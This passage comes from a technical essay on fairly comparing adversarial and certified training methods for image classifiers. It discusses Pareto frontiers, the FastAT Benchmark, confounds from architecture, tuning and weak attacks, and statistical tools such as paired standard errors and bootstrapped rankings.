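AWP is TRADES with an extra step that perturbs the network's weights during training. OA-AT's robust accuracy is higher than AWP's by 1.0 points at 8/255 and 2.8 points at 16/255. Their clean accuracies differ by 0.2 points, which is probably too little to explain either gap. On a larger network, where OA-AT had 85.32% clean accuracy and AWP had 85.36%, OA-AT's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 1.9 points higher.

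FAT, which stops the training attack early, stayed four points above the target. Compared with FAT, OA-AT has 2.7 points more robust accuracy at 8/255 but 4.1 points less clean accuracy, so the table doesn't show which of the two is better.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) reports a sweep of its method, ARoW, over six settings. Across the sweep, clean accuracy fell from 85.30% to 82.53% while robust accuracy rose from 49.66% to 51.33%, a gain of about 0.6 robust points for each clean point lost. TRADES had 82.41% clean and 49.63% robust accuracy, and the nearest ARoW setting was 1.7 points more robust at almost the same clean accuracy. All six ARoW settings beat the TRADES network on both measures, but the table has only one TRADES setting, so it doesn't show how the two methods' curves compare at other clean accuracies.

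Nurlanov and colleagues compared whole curves in 2023, using certified radii instead of accuracy under attack. Their method, ACERT, adjusts the radius it tries to certify for each training image. They varied the weight on the ordinary loss for both ACERT and FastIBP. At 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, ACERT's average certified radius was 18% of the maximum and FastIBP's was 9%. At 38% clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, the figures were 14% and 7%.

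Both leads are twofold, but the radii are small. The maximum radius on CIFAR-10 was 8.8/255, so ACERT's average was about 1.6/255 and FastIBP's about 0.8/255. The lead also depends on the clean accuracy level at which the methods are compared. At the settings that gave each method its best ART score, ACERT was only slightly better on both measures, with 64.6% clean accuracy and a radius of 41.2%, compared with 62.8% and 40.7% for FastIBP.

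### The FastAT Benchmark

In *FastAT Benchmark* (April 2026), Pan and Yao compared over twenty methods, most of them designed to make adversarial training faster. They reimplemented all the methods in one codebase and trained networks with each for 100 epochs, using the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and data augmentation, and no extra data. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a closely related network for TinyImageNet. Each result is an average over three runs. From each run, they kept the version of the network with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out validation images.

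Their Pareto frontiers plot AutoAttack accuracy against training time, not clean accuracy. The tables let us work out the other frontier as well. These are the CIFAR-100 methods on at least one of the two, at 8/255:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time | Clean–robust frontier | Time–robust frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 57.62% | 26.90% | 7,015 s | Yes | Yes |
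| FGSM-UAP | 57.84% | 25.84% | 2,663 s | Yes | No |
| FGSM-MEP-CS | 59.60% | 24.86% | 2,114 s | Yes | No |
| GAT | 65.52% | 22.06% | 2,946 s | Yes | No |
| SSAT | 66.79% | 18.83% | 2,135 s | Yes | No |
| LIET | 50.47% | 26.64% | 2,344 s | No | Yes |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 54.79% | 26.20% | 1,878 s | No | Yes |
| N-AAER | 51.95% | 22.74% | 1,731 s | No | Yes |

Only PGD with weight averaging, which averages the network's weights over the course of training, is on both frontiers. LIET comes within 0.3 points of that method's robust accuracy in a third of the time, but its clean accuracy is 7 points lower. The time frontier alone does not show that difference.

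SSAT has the highest clean accuracy of the 21 methods and one of the lowest robust accuracies. Its clean accuracy alone puts it on the clean–robust frontier, as an undefended network's would. FGSM-UAP and FGSM-MEP-CS are also on the frontier, but both lie below the straight line between PGD with weight averaging and GAT. Choosing at random between the PGD and GAT networks, with suitable probabilities, would therefore beat either method.

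Each method has only one point, so we can't tell whether SSAT has a worse curve than PGD or is further along a similar one. The way Pan and Yao chose the networks may also have hurt SSAT. On CIFAR-10, SSAT had 52.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD but 38.3% under AutoAttack, so a network that did well on the validation images could be much weaker under AutoAttack.

### Cost, tuning and gaps between curves

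Sweeping each method over several settings takes a lot of compute. By Pan and Yao's figures, training all 21 methods once on CIFAR-10 took about 17 GPU hours, so three runs of each took about 52. Three runs at each of five settings would take 260. On TinyImageNet, the same sweep would take about 119 hours for PGD with weight averaging alone. Researchers who know what clean accuracy they need can avoid most of this training by running only a few settings near it.

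Unequal tuning is harder to detect. Researchers know their own method best, and a method with more settings has more chances of a lucky result. Giving each method the same number of training runs helps, although a method with three settings may need more runs than a method with one. Papers should at least report the number of runs and the range of settings tried.

Some curves don't overlap, or overlap only over a narrow range. ACERT's curves came close to the clean accuracy of a normally trained network, but FastIBP's stopped well short. At the low end, we can compare the highest robust accuracy each method reaches with at least a given clean accuracy. At a minimum of 76%, that is 50% for A and 52% for B, even though A has no setting at 76% itself. At the high end, we can extend a curve by using a standard network for some of the inputs. If that network has 95% clean accuracy and no robust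 accuracy, using it for 18% of the inputs would bring B's weak setting up to 86% clean accuracy, with about 37% robust accuracy. A has 46% robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy. The 37% is only a lower bound for B, since a better-tuned B might do much better.

A frontier also leaves many methods unranked, and a tiny difference can keep a method on it. On CIFAR-10, PGD without weight averaging is on Pan and Yao's clean–robust frontier because its clean accuracy is 0.25 points higher than GAT's (85.35% against 85.10%). Its robust accuracy is almost five points lower, so few people would choose it, but a dominance test cannot exclude it.

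### When a stated weight should decide

If we know roughly what share of inputs an attacker will alter, we can rank all the networks. With a share w under attack at the tested radius, the expected accuracy is

$$(1-w)\times\text{clean accuracy}+w\times\text{robust accuracy}$$

Among Pan and Yao's methods on CIFAR-100, PGD with weight averaging is best when w is above 0.62, GAT when w is between 0.28 and 0.62, and SSAT when w is below 0.28. The comparison should also include an undefended network. One with 75% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy would be the best choice for any w below 0.30, so SSAT would no longer be best at any value of w.

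Mistakes under attack may also be more harmful than ordinary ones. If they are k times as harmful, the weight on robust accuracy becomes kw/(kw + 1 − w). With 2% of inputs under attack and k = 50, the weight is about 0.51. The estimate can be rough, since GAT scores highest at any weight from 0.31 to 0.61. Scaling to the best of these 21 methods would have implied a weight of 0.71 and put PGD with weight averaging ahead of GAT, without any estimate of how common or harmful attacks are.

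A weight is most convincing when researchers state it before they see the results and give a reason based on the application. If the application sets a minimum clean accuracy, researchers should judge the methods by comparing them at that level. For a general benchmark, whose users face different attackers and different consequences of errors, it is better to publish the curves and let each user apply a weight or a minimum.

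## Is a measured difference due to the training method?

Comparing two trade-off curves shows the effect of the training method only if the networks differ in nothing else. In published tables, one network may also be larger, trained on more images, better tuned or tested against a weaker attack, and no way of combining the accuracies can correct for these differences. Even when everything else is equal, a small lead may be due to chance.

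### Architecture and data

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) introduced RAAT, which perturbs training images near the decision boundary less than other images. For comparison, they retrained four existing methods on two architectures, with three runs of each. On CIFAR-10, PGD training reached 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack with ResNet-18 and 50.96% with WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network. TRADES reached 47.62% and 51.88% on the same two networks.

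Switching from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10 adds 4.2 points for PGD training, while TRADES leads PGD training by 0.9 points on either network. If one paper had tested PGD training on ResNet-18 and another had tested TRADES on WideResNet-28-10, TRADES would have seemed to lead by 5.1 points, with more than four fifths of that lead due to the architecture.

Training data can matter even more. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, as of April 2026, Gowal and colleagues have two networks with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16. The one trained without extra data has 57.14% robust accuracy and the one trained with it has 65.87%. The leaderboard states the architecture and any extra data for each entry, so readers can restrict a comparison to similar networks. (A few entries, including TRADES, also use a radius of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.)

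### When the better method depends on the architecture

Researchers can separate the effect of the method from that of the architecture by training every architecture with every method. If one method leads by the same amount on all architectures, a single number describes its advantage. If its lead changes with the architecture, method and architecture interact. With two architectures, the interaction is the lead on one minus the lead on the other.

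The table lists some of the leads over PGD training, in percentage points, that Wang and colleagues reported under AutoAttack. Cons-AT trains a model to give similar outputs on two attacked versions of the same image.

| Method | Dataset | Lead, ResNet-18 | Lead, WideResNet-28-10 | Average lead | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Cons-AT | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | −0.13 | 0.43 | −1.11 |
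| TRADES | CIFAR-100 | −0.51 | 0.44 | −0.04 | 0.95 |

On CIFAR-10, TRADES has almost the same lead on both networks, so the average describes it well. Cons-AT's average lead of 0.43 points doesn't match its lead on either network. On CIFAR-100, TRADES and PGD training nearly tie on average, but PGD training is half a point better on the small network and TRADES is almost half a point better on the large one. Averaging a scaled-to-best score over architectures would also hide these differences, so it helps to publish the lead on each architecture in addition to the average.

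These interactions are small, and we should interpret them cautiously. If the paper's error figures are standard deviations over the three runs, the values of −1.11 and 0.95 are each about three standard errors from zero, but we chose them from many possible comparisons after seeing the results. We also can't tell from two architectures whether network size or some other property causes the change. Testing that would take several sizes of the same kind of network.

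### Settings that matter more than the method

Two papers can use the same architecture and data but very different training settings. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lists the settings in 21 implementations of adversarial training for CIFAR-10. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, batches contained 32 to 256 images, and three values were common for weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero.

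They then changed these settings one at a time, mostly for PGD training. These are their results for the three common values of weight decay on WideResNet-34-10:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, ten-step PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Changing only the weight decay changes AutoAttack accuracy by 5.8 points, while clean accuracy stays within 0.3 points. Even when two methods have equal clean accuracy, a difference in their AutoAttack accuracy can therefore come from a badly chosen weight decay.

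Differences in training settings may explain much of the gap between TRADES and PGD training. On the RobustBench leaderboard, TRADES leads the original network of Mądry and colleagues by 9.0 points on WideResNet-34-10 (53.08% against 44.04%). With a weight decay of 0.0005, Pang and colleagues brought PGD training to 52.19% on the same architecture, 0.9 points below that TRADES result. TRADES also improved when they retrained it with better settings, so its true lead may not be 0.9 points.

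Smaller implementation details can also make a method appear to have a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside a network, can use averages from the current batch or from past batches while the trainer builds the attacked images. Using past averages raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on six architectures and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction. A new method whose code happened to use past averages would therefore seem to improve clean accuracy with little loss of robustness.

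When training stops also matters, because robust accuracy can fall late in training. Pang and colleagues note that in earlier benchmarks, stopping PGD training early gave about as much improvement as almost any newer method. It is therefore unfair to compare a new method at its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from some point in training) with an old one at its last checkpoint.

Giving every method identical settings is not always fair either, because the best value of one setting can depend on another. When Pang and colleagues raised the batch size from 128 to 512, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 56.60% to 50.17%. When they also multiplied the learning rate by four, it fell only to 55.49%. The best settings can also depend on the training method. Comparing methods under a common recipe, such as the one in the FastAT Benchmark, shows which works best with that recipe. To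 find out how good each method can be, researchers have to tune each one separately with similar effort. Pang and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets or methods.

### Scores copied from other papers

Retraining rival methods takes a lot of compute, so many papers copy their published scores instead. Wang and colleagues did this in two further tables for CIFAR-100, and both include the rival method MAIL. In the ResNet-18 table, MAIL has 60.74% clean and 22.44% robust accuracy, and the highest average of the nine rivals. In the PreActResNet-18 table, it has 46.50% and 16.70%, and the lowest average of the eleven. The two architectures are so similar that they probably don't explain the 14-point difference in clean accuracy. The scores more likely come from experiments with different settings.

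Wang and colleagues also made a more convincing comparison by adding their method to the code of ReBAT, a strong competing method. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. Both results use the same architecture and most of the same training recipe, but ReBAT's own scores may come from an earlier paper.

### What happens when researchers retune the baselines?

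In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) retuned older methods for certified training, which aims to produce networks whose robustness a program can prove. They put six methods into one codebase, tuned each method's settings, trained the same seven-layer network with each and certified all the networks with the same program. The oldest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes the range of values each layer could produce under any allowed change to the input. TAPS and MTL-IBP are newer methods that combine IBP with PGD attacks.

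| Dataset and radius | Newer method | Published lead over IBP | Lead after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | TAPS | 0.52 points | 0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.47 points | 0.13 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 10.39 points | 8.42 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 8.22 points | 7.91 points |

Retuning removed about 70% of each of the two small leads, but most of the two large ones remained. Neglected baselines are therefore a much stronger reason to doubt small improvements than large ones. One exception is CROWN-IBP, another old method, whose certified accuracy on TinyImageNet rose from 17.93% to 22.14%. It had trailed the newer method STAPS by 4.2 points, but trailed by only 0.2 after retuning.

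For IBP on MNIST, most of the gain seems to have come from tuning. Moving the published settings to the new code raised certified accuracy from 93.10% to 93.18%, and tuning then raised it to 93.80%. But the code can matter a great deal. On a smaller network, with settings tuned for the larger one, MTL-IBP reached 91.45% and IBP 81.81% in an earlier codebase, a lead of almost ten points for MTL-IBP. In the new code, IBP was slightly ahead, with 92.88% to MTL-IBP's 92.49%.

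Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and treated clean accuracy as secondary, so some methods also moved along their trade-off curves. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, STAPS gained 1.2 points of certified accuracy over its published result but lost 2.7 points of clean accuracy. Whether methods received equal training also depends on whether we count epochs or time. All the methods trained for 160 epochs in this setting, but TAPS took about nine times as long to train as IBP.

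### Stronger attacks change the order

A fair comparison also needs an attack that works equally well on every network. The most robust entry on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 leaderboard is a WideResNet-94-16 with 73.71% robust accuracy. Adding MeanSparse, an operation applied after training to simplify the network's internal features, raises its AutoAttack accuracy to 75.28%, an apparent gain of 1.6 points. But a stronger attack, which computes gradients using a smooth approximation of MeanSparse, lowers the result to 73.10%. The leaderboard ranks entries by the best known attack, so it places the original network above the MeanSparse version.

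Two other additions to existing networks follow the same pattern:

| Addition | Original network, best known attack | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all three cases, the additions appear to improve robustness under AutoAttack but reduce it under the best known attack. The neural ODE block, which treats part of the network as a differential equation, fails against attacks built for the original network. A stronger attack might also lower the original networks' scores, so we can't be certain that the additions do harm, but there is no longer any evidence that they help.

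Running the same attack for more steps may not reveal such a problem. Wang and colleagues retrained four existing methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Of these, MART has the highest accuracy under PGD with ten steps (53.61%) and with a hundred steps (52.83%), but the lowest under AutoAttack (46.70%). Wang and colleagues also used ten-step PGD to choose the checkpoint from each run, so the same problem may affect that choice.

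For networks without adversarial training, the number of attack steps can greatly change the measured robustness. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 ordinary pretrained image networks on the same 994 images, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. Raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 200 lowered retention from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points. The 200-step attacks took 41 GPU-hours, compared with about two for the 10-step attacks.

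Retention after ten steps did not predict which networks would lose most (rank correlation −0.006). A quantity that Huang and colleagues call drift predicted this much better (0.811). The ten-step attack and a single step each reduce the gap between the score of the correct label and that of its closest competitor. Drift is the difference between these two reductions, divided by the reduction that the gradient predicts for one step. A large drift means that the attack was still finding much more damaging changes after its first step, so a longer attack may find more. If only 11 networks could have had the 200-step attack, choosing those with the most drift would have found 11 of the 17 fragile ones, compared with five if they had been chosen for the highest retention.

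This result matters less for comparisons between adversarially trained networks. Huang and colleagues also tested four robust networks, and none lost any retention when the attack went from 10 to 200 steps, although the radius was small for networks of this kind. The risk is greatest when a pool mixes robust networks with ordinary or lightly adapted ones, because a short attack could overstate an ordinary network's robust accuracy.

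### How much can the choice of test images change the result?

Once the conditions are equal, we can ask whether a lead is larger than chance would produce. If a network has accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the standard error of that accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 points with 10,000 test images and 1.6 points with 1,000. If two such networks are tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference between them is 0.7 points with 10,000 images each and 2.2 points with 1,000 each. A one-point lead with 1,000 images each would therefore be very weak evidence that one network is more accurate.

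Testing both networks on the same images usually gives a more precise comparison, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Let b be the number of images that only one network gets right, and c the number that only the other gets right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Mao and colleagues, for example, trained a five-layer and a seven-layer network with IBP and tried to certify both on the 10,000 MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3. Certification failed on 771 images for the smaller network and 620 for the larger one. It failed for both networks on 526 images, for only the smaller one on 245, and for only the larger one on 94. The larger network was therefore certified on 151 more images, a difference of 1.51 percentage points with a standard error of 0.18. Ignoring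 the pairing would give a standard error of 0.36.

Certification often succeeds or fails on the same images for networks trained by different methods. For six certified training methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it succeeded for all the networks or failed for all of them on 7,474 of 10,000 images. If the failures were independent, we would expect about 784 such images.

Published accuracies alone don't give b and c. On the leaderboard, the original network leads its MeanSparse version by 0.61 points, or 61 images out of 10,000. If exactly one of the two networks is correct on 300 images, that lead is about 3.5 standard errors, but if the number is 1,500, it is about 1.6. Researchers can settle such questions by publishing each network's result for every image.

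### Variation between training runs

A paired comparison can show whether two particular networks differ, but not whether their training methods do, because the same method would produce a different network if run again with a different random seed. Researchers therefore have to train several networks with each method. Testing the same two networks on more images or repeating the attack doesn't account for this variation.

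Wang and colleagues tested two versions of RAAT on CIFAR-10. On both architectures, the better version leads the best of the four older methods by 0.22 points under AutoAttack, but which version is better depends on the architecture. Each result is an average over three runs, and if the error figures are standard deviations, the standard error of either lead is about 0.2 points. Both leads could easily be due to chance. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, we would need about 30 runs of each method to detect a true difference of 0.22 points four times out of five at the 5% significance level. Detecting a true difference of 0.5 points would take about seven.

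Larger differences can be clear after a few runs. Huang and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning ViT-B/16 for robustness, with four runs of each. After 200 attack steps, retention was between 37.1% and 38.4% for their own method and between 31.1% and 34.3% for the other. If the two methods were equally good, there would be about a 3% chance (2 of 70 possible arrangements) that all four runs of one would beat all four of the other.

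Reporting the best run instead of the average biases the result upward. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers on certified training ran training three times with different random seeds and reported only the best result. If the standard deviation across runs is 0.3 points, the best of three runs is about 0.25 points above the average.

Tuning can have a similar effect. Mao and colleagues use one fixed seed for their main results and also report averages over three seeds. The main certified accuracy is higher than the average in 23 of 30 cases. For example, MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a main result of 64.41% and an average of 64.00%. We would expect this pattern if some of the chosen settings happened to suit the fixed seed or the test images. Choosing the settings on separate validation images and then training new networks with new seeds would avoid this bias.

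### Bootstrapping a whole ranking

The uncertainty in a scaled-to-best score is harder to calculate, because chance affects the best accuracies in the denominators too. A bootstrap estimates it by repeatedly resampling the results:

1. Draw as many test images as there are in the test set, with replacement. Use the same draw for every method and radius, and for both clean and attacked images.
2. For each method and setting, draw from its training runs, also with replacement.
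3. Recompute every accuracy, then the best accuracy in each setting, then the scores and their order.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. Count how often each method comes first, and record the difference between each pair of scores.

Recomputing the best accuracies for each draw accounts for a dependence between the scores that fixed denominators would leave out. For example, B's robust accuracy at 16/255 is also the denominator in A's score, so a draw that favours B lowers A's score.

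For methods A and B, A's lead in the scaled-to-best score is 0.0058 before rounding. The table gives the approximate share of draws in which A would stay ahead if only the test images varied:

| Test images | Networks' results unrelated | Networks agree on which images are hardest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 99% |

Real networks would probably fall between the two columns. Differences between training runs add uncertainty. With three runs per method and radius, and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the 99% falls to about 94%. If the networks' results are unrelated, over 60% of the variance in the lead comes from the two robust accuracies at 16/255, because dividing by 24% magnifies small errors. Testing on more images at the largest radius would therefore reduce the uncertainty most.

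A bootstrap over only three runs underestimates the variance between runs, giving on average two thirds of the true value. It also doesn't correct the upward bias from picking the highest of several noisy accuracies, or account for a weak attack or a badly tuned baseline, which affect every resample alike.

It also doesn't apply to other architectures unless we resample those as well. Huang and colleagues did this for the correlation of 0.811 by drawing whole families of networks at random and then individual networks within each family. Even with 42 networks in seven families, the 95% interval ran from 0.42 to 0.95. The tables of Wang and colleagues include only two architectures, so we would learn almost nothing about a third by resampling them.
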